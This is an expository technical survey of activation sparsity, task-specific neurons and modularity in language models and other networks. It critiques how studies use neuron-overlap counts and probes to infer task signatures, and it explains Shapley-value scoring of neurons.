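The gated blocks of current language models produce hardly any exact zeros. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) measured a model that contains both gated SwiGLU neurons and neurons with squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares the rest. Zeros made up 85.7% of the squared ReLU activations but only about one in 85 million of the SwiGLU activations.

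If "active" means nonzero, then, every SwiGLU neuron is always active. A more useful measure is how many activations can be set to zero without harming the model. Szatkowski and colleagues choose which ones to set to zero with a rule called top-p. For each token, the rule keeps the largest activations, ignoring their signs, until their sizes add up to a fraction p of the total. The activations it keeps count as active. If a token's activations are 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their sizes add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps 5 and −3 and sets the other four to zero. With p = 0.9, it also keeps the 1.

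To choose p, they ran each model on nine standard tests, including trivia questions and common-sense reasoning, with smaller and smaller values of p. They define critical sparsity as the largest percentage of zeros at which a model still keeps 99% of its original accuracy. The table shows critical sparsity for the activations in the middle of the MLP block, for both base models and versions trained further to follow instructions.

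| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models again tend to be sparser, though Qwen is irregular. All of them are much less sparse than T5, where 97% of activations were exactly zero and could be removed without any effect. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, about 4,200 of the 10,240 neurons in each layer remain active on a typical token. Szatkowski and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on sparsity, and a more careful method might remove more activations.

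The 99% standard is also a choice, because predictions worsen smoothly as more activations are set to zero, with no obvious cutoff between unimportant and important neurons. In the experiments with partial gating, setting the smallest half of a SwiGLU model's activations to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 13.97 to 14.02. Setting 70% to zero raised it to 14.32, and 80% to 14.96. Top-p can also classify nearly all neurons as inactive if a single very large activation makes up most of the total.

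Critical sparsity also varied from task to task. The clearest example is LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing one word after another. It could lose 83% of its activations on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. These figures show how many neurons each task needs, but not whether different tasks use the same neurons.

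Some of the largest models are also designed to be sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128. Szatkowski and colleagues found that activations were sparse inside the experts as well, and that the average sparsity was nearly the same for every task.

### Five arithmetic rules in one small network

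Nothing in particular encouraged these models to keep their tasks apart. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether making the weights sparse would encourage this separation. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. It receives two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and has to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) all at once, with seven output neurons for each answer.

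The researchers trained some networks normally and others with a penalty. The penalised networks minimise

error + l × (average size of the weights in each matrix, summed over the matrices)

where l sets the strength of the penalty. Every non-zero weight now has a cost, so training tends to keep a weight only if it reduces the error by enough to be worth it.

To find out what each weight was for, they silenced it by setting it to zero and left everything else alone. The score of weight q for rule r is the average squared change in that rule's output:

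S(r, q) = average of ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x with q silenced)‖²

They did this for all 194,700 weights. In each weight matrix, they counted the top quarter of the weights for each rule as important for that rule.

The modularity score then measures how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. After adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs, the researchers turn a weight's five scores into shares p_r that add up to 1, counting only the rules for which the weight is important. They then compute

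z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's z ranges from 0, if it matters equally for all five rules, to 1, if it matters for only one. A weight that matters equally for two rules and not at all for the others has z = 0.375, and one that does so for three rules has z = 0.167. The modularity of a whole matrix is the average z of its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

In the matrix leading into the third hidden layer, the deepest block, the median score over 30 networks was 0.277 without the penalty, which is what weights shared by two or three rules would give. With a penalty of strength 5, the median was 0.883, about what weights with 95% of their importance on a single rule would give. (Strength 5 on the paper's scale corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in the actual training.) Most of the rise came late. The score was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data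 and reached 0.883 after 5,000. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise the median further (0.874). The first layer's weights remained comparatively unspecialised throughout.

These medians come from an estimate that takes less computation, multiplying each weight by the derivative of the output instead of silencing the weight. Derivatives can mislead badly, as they did for the film-review sentences, but silencing the weights directly gave the same pattern here. Modularity rose in the second and third blocks up to strength 5 and then levelled off.

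The form of the penalty also mattered. When Shi and colleagues penalised the squares of the weights, the subnetworks were larger and less specialised. A squared penalty pushes hard on large weights but hardly at all on small ones, so many small weights never reach zero. A penalty on the absolute value pushes equally hard on weights of any size.

A high modularity score doesn't prove that the important weights are enough to do the job. So the researchers kept only the weights for one rule and silenced all the others. The remaining subnetwork still did well on its own rule and worse on the other four. The separation was far from complete, however. In a related experiment that gave one rule extra weight during training, a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own rule was only 0.16 to 0.19 higher than on the others in two of the conditions, and the gap was smaller in another two. (Accuracy counts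 individual binary digits, so even a subnetwork that knows nothing about a rule would get many of them right.)

In the most impressive result, the researchers computed a(a + b) by feeding the addition subnetwork's answer into the multiplication subnetwork together with a. At strengths 5 and 10, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network's own answer, without retraining. That would be hard to explain unless the two subnetworks really were adding and multiplying.

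In a toy network like this, the researchers know exactly what the tasks are, and they can train 30 copies, change only the penalty, and silence every weight. They therefore have good evidence that the penalty caused the specialisation. They also found task-selective subnetworks in tasks involving logical rules and pictures of digits, and in a tiny transformer.

But the results don't transfer easily to signatures in language models. The specialisation here is in the weights, and because the network computes all five rules on every input, its activations can't show which rule it is computing. Each rule also has its own output neurons, which makes separation near the output easier, whereas a language model uses the same vocabulary for sums and poems. Language-model training also commonly uses weight decay, which shrinks weights in much the same way as the squared penalty that worked less well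 here. Shi and colleagues leave open whether their method would find such subnetworks when nobody has defined the tasks in advance.

### Recurrent networks that switch between tasks

Neuroscientists have trained networks whose situation is closer to a language model's, because the networks do one task at a time and have to switch between tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those that laboratories give to monkeys. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay, and then responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. An extra input specifies the task.

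The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied with the stimulus during each stage of each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles. The groups mostly corresponded to stages that several tasks share, such as remembering a direction, remembering a category or giving a delayed response. In the two tasks above, the network stored the direction in the same ring of stable activity patterns. A few unusual stages had their own neurons, for example in a task that required an immediate response in the opposite direction.

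Silencing a group of neurons impaired the matching tasks. For example, silencing the neurons for delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Much larger networks without any noise also shared their neurons, so a lack of space doesn't explain the sharing.

So these networks divide the work by the steps that make up tasks, rather than by whole tasks. If language models do something similar, a group of neurons that looks like a signature of translation might be a signature of one step in it, such as looking up a word, and would also be active in other tasks that use this step.

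Whether the division was visible in single neurons depended on the activation function. In networks whose activations could not be negative, each neuron varied strongly in only a few stages. With tanh, which allows negative values, similar groupings were spread across mixtures of neurons. This is probably because the network must keep some computations from interfering with each other, which it can do by using perpendicular directions. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both use both neurons. Without negative values, two patterns can be perpendicular only if they share no active neurons, like (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gated language models have negative activations, so there may be less pressure on them than on T5 to use separate neurons for separate computations.

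Other multitask networks also mix shared and specialised neurons. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, every network trained on five choice tasks had a group of neurons active in all five tasks and other groups that specialised in one or two. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that learning several tasks makes recurrent networks more modular than learning one. Training in *Growing Brains* favoured short connections, and neurons with similar functions ended up next to each other.

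A network can have sparse activations, none of them negative, without each neuron having a single role. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) gave recurrent ReLU networks noisy measurements of a hidden point and several tasks, each of which was to judge which side of a particular line the point was on. The networks solved all the tasks by estimating the point's position. Their activity was sparse, but individual neurons responded to mixtures of the point's coordinates.

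## Reading the task from activations: overlap counts and probes

Researchers commonly use two methods to tell which task a language model is doing from its activations. They list the most active neurons for each task and count how many the lists share, or they train a probe to predict the task. Both methods tend to find large differences between tasks, but the prompts also differ in wording, so these differences could come from the wording rather than the task.

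### Counting shared neurons

Kabakibo and colleagues counted shared neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. They used three tasks: answering questions about everyday physical situations, summarising news articles, and translating German into English. They scored each neuron by adding up the size of its activation over all tokens,

s_n = Σ_t |a_n(t)|

and kept the top 40% of neurons in each layer. To measure overlap within a task, they split its prompts into ten groups of ten, made a list for each group and compared the lists. The average overlap ranged from 58.6% for the physical questions to 69.5% for the summaries. When they made one list per task and compared the tasks, the overlap was only about 24% to 26%. They concluded that each task has its own specialised neurons.

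Even random lists would share some neurons. Suppose a layer has N neurons and each list contains a random share p of them. A neuron on the first list has a probability p of being on the second, so the lists have about p²N neurons in common. Together they contain 2pN neurons, minus the p²N that this counts twice. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.4, this is 0.4/1.6 = 25%. Each layer of Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons, so two random lists of 3,277 would share about 1,311 of the 5,243 neurons that appear on at least one list. If the 24% to 26% is a Jaccard overlap, the lists for two tasks are about as similar as two random lists.

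Unfortunately, the paper doesn't define its measure of overlap, and the possible definitions lead to very different conclusions.

| Shared neurons divided by | Two random lists | What 24–26% between tasks would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons on either list (Jaccard) | 25% | The lists are no more alike than random ones |
| Neurons on one list | 40% | The lists are less alike than random ones |
| All neurons in the layer | 16% | Each list shares 60–65% of its neurons with the other |

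The last definition can't apply to the overlap within a task, because that definition gives values of at most 40%. But if it applied to the overlap between tasks, two tasks would share about as many neurons as two groups of prompts from the same task.

The paper gives a second figure for the overlap between tasks, 68% to 72%, which seems to come from the same model, three tasks and top 40% of neurons. Kabakibo and colleagues use this higher figure as evidence that a core of neurons is active on every task, and the lower one as evidence that each task has neurons of its own. They do not explain the difference, and different definitions of overlap don't account for it. If two tasks share 68% to 72% of each list, their Jaccard overlap is 52% to 56%, and the shared neurons make up 27% to 29% of the layer. If the higher figure is right, and uses the same measure as the overlap within a task, the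 lists barely distinguish the tasks.

The lower figure would be odd in any case, because some neurons respond strongly to almost any text, which should push the overlap between any two tasks above the level for random lists. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) excludes the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity before comparing domains, because these neurons are highly active in all of them. The overlap within a task should therefore be clearly higher than the overlap between tasks by the same measure, not just above chance.

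Chance overlap is much smaller for short lists. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked inside an older language model for signs of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. For each of six AI text generators, they found between 45 and 62 useful dimensions out of 9,216. The formula gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.003 for random lists of that size. The real lists for different generators had an overlap of roughly 0.07, about 24 times as much, so even this small overlap is good evidence that the lists have something in common.

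### Neurons that follow the text

Kabakibo and colleagues built on *CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024), a method for running language models faster. *CoreInfer* selects the neurons with the largest positive activations for each token, then keeps those that appear most often across the passage as its "core neurons". These lists are quite stable once a passage is long enough. Adding 64 tokens to a passage of 256 changed only 6% of its core neurons.

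The group compared core neurons for news reports on business, sport, science and world affairs. Reports on the same topic had similar core neurons, and the topics formed separate clusters, more clearly in the deeper layers. The model performed the same task on every report, so changing the topic was enough to change the core neurons. The tasks that Kabakibo and colleagues compared differ in topic, length and language, since one contains German.

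Programming languages offer a finer comparison, because some of them look much more alike than others. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, measured how often each neuron was active on English and on 11 programming languages. They scaled the 12 frequencies to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy,

−Σ p_z log p_z

where p_z is the scaled frequency for language z. A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and a neuron that is equally active in all 12 has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. The researchers counted neurons with low entropy as language-specific and then silenced them.

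In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing a language's neurons usually harmed that language more than the others. The difference was much less clear for Java and C#, which have similar syntax. In CodeLlama 7B, which specialises in code, only English had a clear set of its own neurons. Language-specific neurons were therefore easiest to find where the texts differed most. Task format may also matter. When Li and Subramani compared causally important components instead of active ones, some of the most similar tasks shared a multiple-choice format.

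Kabakibo and colleagues tested whether their lists are useful. They loaded 70% of the neurons in most layers, starting with those that ranked highest for the task and then adding generally active ones, and let CoreInfer choose among them. On a set of reading questions, Llama 3.2 3B gave exactly the right answer 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.26% with a random 70% of neurons. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 35.7% with the selected neurons and 29.7% with random ones.

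So the lists contain useful neurons, at least in Llama. But many of the selected neurons are active on everything, and losing those would harm performance on any task. A better test of whether the rest are specific to a task would be to load the translation neurons, ask the reading questions, and see how much accuracy falls.

### Recall and reasoning

A more ambitious claim is that recalling a fact and reasoning through several steps use different neurons. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt and gave each neuron i a selectivity score,

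S_i = |P_i(active in recall) − P_i(active in reasoning)|

A neuron that is active on 27 of the 30 recall questions and 3 of the 30 reasoning questions scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To count as task-specific, a neuron also had to have activations that differed significantly between the two sets, after a strict correction for the number of neurons tested, and by more than one standard deviation on average. Nearly a third of the MLP neurons qualified, and most of these were active on almost every question of one kind and hardly any of the other.

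The researchers wanted the two sets to differ only in the kind of thinking they require. They describe the prompts as equal in length and matched in form, but their examples do not fit this description. The recall example, "What is the capital of France?", has six words. The matching reasoning question has 17 words, stating that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asking which continent Paris is in.

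These two questions differ in several ways besides reasoning. The second starts with "If" and asks for a continent instead of a city. It also contains the answer, "Europe", whereas the recall question does not contain "Paris". So a neuron that responds to conditional sentences, longer prompts, or an answer the model can copy could get a high score even if it is unrelated to reasoning.

The reasoning set also included puzzles from linguistics olympiads. One gives seven sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with their English translations, and the solver must translate three new sentences. Almost any neuron sensitive to unfamiliar words could distinguish this puzzle from a question about France.

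The strict significance test makes it unlikely that these neurons qualified by luck, but it can't rule out that they respond to differences in wording. The cross-validation, in which the researchers checked that the same neurons stood out in different parts of the data, can't rule this out either. If every part contains the same kinds of prompt, a neuron that responds to the word "If" will stand out in all of them. The two sets of prompts are so different that a third of the neurons may well respond differently to them.

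The results by layer are also hard to interpret. Fartale and colleagues describe the early layers as mainly serving recall and the later ones as mainly serving reasoning. But only three layers consistently favoured reasoning in cross-validation, and two of them were layers 1 and 2. The layers that favoured recall ranged from layer 3 to layer 25.

Their best evidence is causal. When they disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that favoured recall, accuracy fell by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. When they disabled the parts that favoured reasoning, it fell by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning. Disabling random parts of the same size changed accuracy by about 2%. This suggests that the two sets of questions depend on partly different components, although these could still be components for reading long conditional sentences or Chickasaw. The test also had only 30 questions of each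 kind, so a fall of 15% is four or five answers.

### When each label has its own dataset

Probes have the same problem, and their ability to use small differences makes it worse. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on three types of reasoning, with 250 questions for each. The types were deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy.

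However, each type came from a different dataset, as is common in such studies. The deduction questions came with a passage of context, and the abduction questions had two options while the others had four. A probe could therefore get every label right by identifying the dataset, and a second probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100% accurate.

Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the probe's inputs everything they could predict linearly from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

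That conclusion is too strong. Removing the effect of the dataset essentially means subtracting each dataset's average from its activations. This leaves the three groups with nearly the same average, so a linear probe has very little to tell them apart by. Because each type of reasoning has its own dataset, this would happen even if the model reasoned in three completely different ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the effects of option count and length. Their experiment does show that 100% accuracy is no evidence for separate types of reasoning when each type has its own dataset.

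They also tried to change how the model reasons by adding the difference between two types' average activations to the model's own activations while it wrote its answer. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers they tested, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. About a quarter of the random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). But the test used at most 15 questions, so it would probably have missed anything but a large effect.

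### Holding out whole subjects

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) avoided many of these problems in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*. They used five recent models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B, and Gemma 4 31B. All the questions came from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, so the format was the same throughout.

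The researchers chose eight subjects they labelled as knowledge, including anatomy, law and prehistory, and eight they labelled as reasoning, including algebra, formal logic and physics. They took 100 questions from each subject and recorded the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before it answered. In each layer, they recorded the output of the attention block (or its equivalent), the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream. A 32-layer model therefore has 96 places where a signature could be.

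To choose one of these places, they compared the distance between the two groups' average activations with the spread inside the groups:

R = ‖μ_K − μ_R‖² / (total variance of K + total variance of R)

Here μ_K and μ_R are the averages for the knowledge and reasoning questions. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 4, then R = 4/8 = 0.5. The probe uses the place with the highest R.

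They then trained the probe on some of the subjects and tested it on others. If anatomy is in the test set, for example, the probe's training data contains no anatomy questions. The probe can label anatomy correctly only if anatomy resembles the other knowledge subjects more than it resembles the reasoning subjects.

The usual method is to split the questions at random, so every subject appears in both training and testing. A probe can then succeed by learning to recognise each subject, such as anatomy or algebra, and the label that goes with it, without finding anything that the knowledge subjects have in common. This would work even if the subjects were labelled arbitrarily.

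To show this, the researchers split the subjects alphabetically, which puts abstract algebra and anatomy in one group and medical genetics and prehistory in the other. A probe on OLMo's activations scored 0.802 on this meaningless split when every subject appeared in both training and testing, but 0.574 when whole subjects were held out.

(The scores are macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of the true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the two labels. Here a score of 0.5 is about what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect.)

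The number of subjects also matters for judging significance. The 1,600 questions come from only 16 subjects, and all questions in a subject share the same label. Shuffling the labels of individual questions is therefore misleading, because it gives different labels to questions from the same subject, which makes the labels much harder to predict than any real division of the subjects. On the alphabetical split, this kind of shuffle gave a p-value of 0.0001 for a meaningless score of 0.802.

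So the researchers shuffled the labels of whole subjects instead. They tried all 12,870 ways to label eight of the 16 subjects as knowledge. For each labelling, they chose the best place again and retrained the probe. Choosing again is important because the best of 96 places will look fairly good by luck alone, and the shuffled labels should have the same advantage. The p-value is the share of labellings that score at least as high as the real one. Han and colleagues used a similar shuffle to compare tasks by their causally important neurons, with 10,000 random reassignments of tasks to domains.

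The real labels scored between 0.78 and 0.81 in all five models, with p-values from 0.0016 to 0.0042. In OLMo, only 20 of the 12,870 labellings did as well. These are ten ways of dividing the subjects, including the real one, each counted twice because swapping the names "knowledge" and "reasoning" doesn't change the score. What the probe learned therefore extends to new subjects.

### How much the prompt gives away

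The result might reflect only differences in wording, such as the case descriptions in law questions and the symbols in algebra questions. Prompt length also differed in OLMo, where the knowledge prompts averaged 179 tokens and the reasoning prompts 135.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad trained classifiers on the prompts alone, without a language model, to test how much the wording reveals. They used TF-IDF, which counts the words or short strings of characters in a text and gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. The classifier using single words and word pairs scored 0.701, and the one using strings of three to five characters scored 0.768. Both scores were significant.

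To compare the activations fairly with the prompt text, they then reduced the activations and the text's character counts to 64 numbers each and trained the same kind of classifier on both. The classifier trained on character counts scored 0.755. The one trained on activations scored slightly higher in every model, but never significantly. The table shows this gain and the place with the highest R in each of three sets of tasks.

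| Model | Score from activations | Gain over prompt text | p-value of gain | Best place, MMLU | Best place, MMLU-Pro | Best place, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.781 | 0.048 | 0.29 | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 3, MLP | Layer 5, attention |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.18 | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 0, MLP | Layer 8, attention |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.805 | 0.047 | 0.29 | Layer 2, MLP | Layer 1, attention | Layer 11, attention |
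| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.796 | 0.017 | 0.44 | Layer 1, attention | Layer 11, MLP | Layer 5, MLP |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.805 | 0.051 | 0.30 | Layer 23, MLP | Layer 12, attention | Layer 14, MLP |

(The scores in the second column come from the main probe, which uses more than 64 numbers. "Attention" includes other methods of moving information between tokens.)

MMLU-Pro is a harder exam collection with ten options per question, and the mixed tasks range from trivia to murder mysteries. If a model had a particular place that distinguishes knowledge from reasoning, that place should distinguish them best in all three sets. No model had the same best place in all three, and only OLMo and Apertus had the same one in both exam collections.

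The best place also depended on the formula. R does not adjust for how much more some directions naturally vary than others. Correcting for this changed the best place in every model, under all three settings tested. In OLMo, it moved from the MLP output of layer 3 to the residual stream of layer 21, 20 or 6, depending on the setting. Someone who wanted to monitor or edit a "reasoning layer" would have little reason to choose one of these over another.

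In another test, the researchers removed from the activations whatever they could predict linearly from the prompt text. The scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.70, and none met their threshold of p < 0.01, although four of the five had p < 0.05. The remaining activations still identified which of the 16 subjects a question came from, with scores of 0.77 to 0.96, compared with about 0.06 for guessing. So the method left plenty of information about individual subjects in the activations, but much less that grouped the subjects into knowledge and reasoning.

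### What the experiment could have missed

A gain that isn't significant may still be real. With shuffled labels, the activations outscored the prompt text by more than about 0.11 to 0.13, depending on the model, in 5% of cases. A convincing gain would therefore have to be at least that large, or about 0.87 from activations against 0.755 from text. The positive gains in all five models are weaker evidence than they look, because the models all answered the same questions and the average gain with shuffled labels was also slightly positive.

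Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured how large an effect had to be for them to detect it. They divided the subjects into two arbitrary groups and added an artificial difference between the groups to OLMo's activations, repeating this for ten random directions. They then ran the probe with the effect of the prompt text removed. The test detected none of the ten differences when the groups were up to two standard deviations apart along the chosen direction, and five when they were four standard deviations apart.

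A difference of four standard deviations is so large that, if the activations followed a bell curve, anyone who knew the direction could sort about 98% of the questions correctly. But the probe has to find the direction from a handful of subjects, among thousands of possible directions. The researchers also tried a version that chose the place again each time and compared activations with prompt text. It found none of the ten differences, even at four standard deviations, because R never selected the place with the artificial difference.

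They therefore say that their results can't exclude moderate effects. They also tested only one coarse pair of labels, which are imperfect because clinical questions often require inference and physics questions require facts. The subjects also differ in difficulty, and holding out whole subjects doesn't remove that difference. A narrower distinction, such as looking up one fact versus combining two, might have a clearer signature.

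The results could also depend on when the activations are measured. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, with extended thinking switched off where available, so the models had not yet written any reasoning. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt clustered by the letter the model was about to answer, so they removed the answer options and averaged activations over the whole question. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad list averaging over tokens among the methods they have yet to test.

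*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, compared probes with a text classifier that was given only the prompt. The probes were only modestly better before the model reasoned, much as in the exam experiment, but substantially better afterwards. The larger gap may reflect computation that the prompt does not reveal, but the model's written reasoning may also have simply stated the decision. Giving the classifier that reasoning as well would make the comparison fairer.

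Classifiers that use activations can also clearly outperform those that use text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. A classifier based on word counts, trained on the same artificial conversations, did significantly worse on the evaluation datasets. One likely reason is that activations represent meaning, which transfers to new wording better than word counts do. But a conversation can be high-stakes whatever the model does with it, so even a very accurate probe may be detecting a property of the text. Probes for truthfulness have to do more than identify the task, because they compare different answers within the same task.

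### Decoding a label and finding a shared computation

Decoding a label only requires the activations to contain that information. It doesn't show that the tasks with that label share a computation, meaning that the model processes them all in a common way that it doesn't use for other tasks. For example, a model could represent the subject of every question perfectly and still answer them all by the same method.

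Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, broke down the activations of DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled photographs, into 32,000 recurring patterns. They then trained separate probes to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth. The probes relied on different patterns, often with little overlap. For example, the outlining probe mainly used patterns that mark the edges of objects. DINOv2 does the same computation on a photograph whichever probe the researchers attach, so the differences between tasks lie in what each probe reads from the activations.

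Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They studied 939,008 neurons in three models and calculated how each neuron's average activity was divided among four broad academic subjects. A neuron equally active across all four would have 25% of its activity in each. No neuron had more than 60% in any one subject, and 99% of neurons had less than 39%. Yet a probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy.

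A probe can do this by adding up many small differences. Suppose 1,000 neurons each differ between two subjects by a tenth of a standard deviation, and vary independently. Any one neuron is almost useless for telling the subjects apart. But the sum of all 1,000 differs by 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The sums for the two subjects are more than three standard deviations apart, so a simple cutoff would sort about 94% of questions correctly, even though no neuron specialises in either subject.

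The results differed when the researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one of these. Silencing the 2% of neurons most selective for a language damaged that language at least 37 times as much as the others, on average, after subtracting the effect of silencing random neurons. For academic subjects, the ratio was at most 2.4. Armstrong and colleagues describe the subject results as flat, though a ratio of 2.4 would suggest weak specialisation.

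Even neurons this selective may contribute to other tasks. The researchers found the code neurons by their activity on computer programs, but the models evidently also needed them to solve mathematical word problems written in English. Silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy on these problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. Silencing the English neurons lowered accuracy less than silencing the code neurons in all three models.

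## Scoring neurons by their contribution: Neuron Shapley

A neuron's activity poorly predicts how much the network's output depends on it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan removed filters one at a time from an image network and measured how much the score for the predicted label fell (*How Important Is a Neuron?*, 2018). Among the ten most active filters for each photograph, the correlation between activation and this drop was only 0.07.

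Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, show how some scores misjudge neurons' contributions, using a network of four ReLU neurons that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One neuron has an output weight of zero, so it has no effect, but it still gets a positive score if neurons are scored by how often they are active. Scores based on the derivative of the error also fail. This network never makes an error, so the derivative is zero and all four neurons score zero, including the three that produce the output.

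Ancona and colleagues therefore turned to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Ghorbani and Zou proposed the same idea that year and called it Neuron Shapley. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that work from 2014 and 2018 had already used Shapley values to prune networks. But Ghorbani and Zou found a faster way to estimate the values, which let them score every filter in a large image network.

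### Dividing the credit

Ghorbani and Zou define V(S) as the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are working and every other neuron's output is fixed at its average over a set of validation images. They do not retrain the network after switching neurons off. V can be any performance metric, such as overall accuracy, accuracy on zebras, or accuracy on one group of people.

Switching on neuron i when the neurons in S are already working changes performance by V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S). The Shapley value of neuron i is an average of these changes:

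φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of neurons, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. More simply, if we switch the neurons on one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance when we switch it on, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C. Its performance is 1 if C and at least one of A and B are working, and 0 otherwise. There are six possible orders:

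| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total performance that has all of these properties:

- **Zero contribution:** a neuron that never changes performance, whichever others are working, scores zero.
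- **Symmetry:** two neurons that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Additivity:** if V is the sum of two measures, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores on the two. Hospitals could therefore score a shared network on their own private data and simply add up the results.

The proof breaks V into pieces, each of which is 1 if every neuron in a particular group is working and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside the group must score zero on that piece, and those inside must share the 1 equally. In the example, V is the piece for A and C, plus the piece for B and C, minus the piece for all three. A therefore gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as in the table.

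The scores add up to the full network's performance minus its performance with every neuron off, as Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) explain in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*. Ghorbani and Zou write that the scores add up to the full network's performance, which is true only if performance is zero with every neuron off. That is nearly the case with 1,000 classes, but a network with two possible answers could still be right about half the time by chance.

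### Why removing one neuron at a time is not enough

Leave-one-out scoring, the obvious alternative, removes one neuron at a time from the full network and records the drop in performance. In the example, C scores 1 and A and B each score 0. Someone using these scores to shrink the network might delete both A and B, and performance would fall to zero.

Something very similar happens in real language models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found four neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and set every combination of them to zero. The table shows the resulting perplexity (higher is worse).

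| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

These figures are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the four neurons, with the rest of the model left intact. Suppose V is the negative base-10 logarithm of perplexity, so that a tenfold rise in perplexity lowers V by 1. Each neuron then has a Shapley value between 1.23 and 1.25, but a leave-one-out score of at most 0.013.

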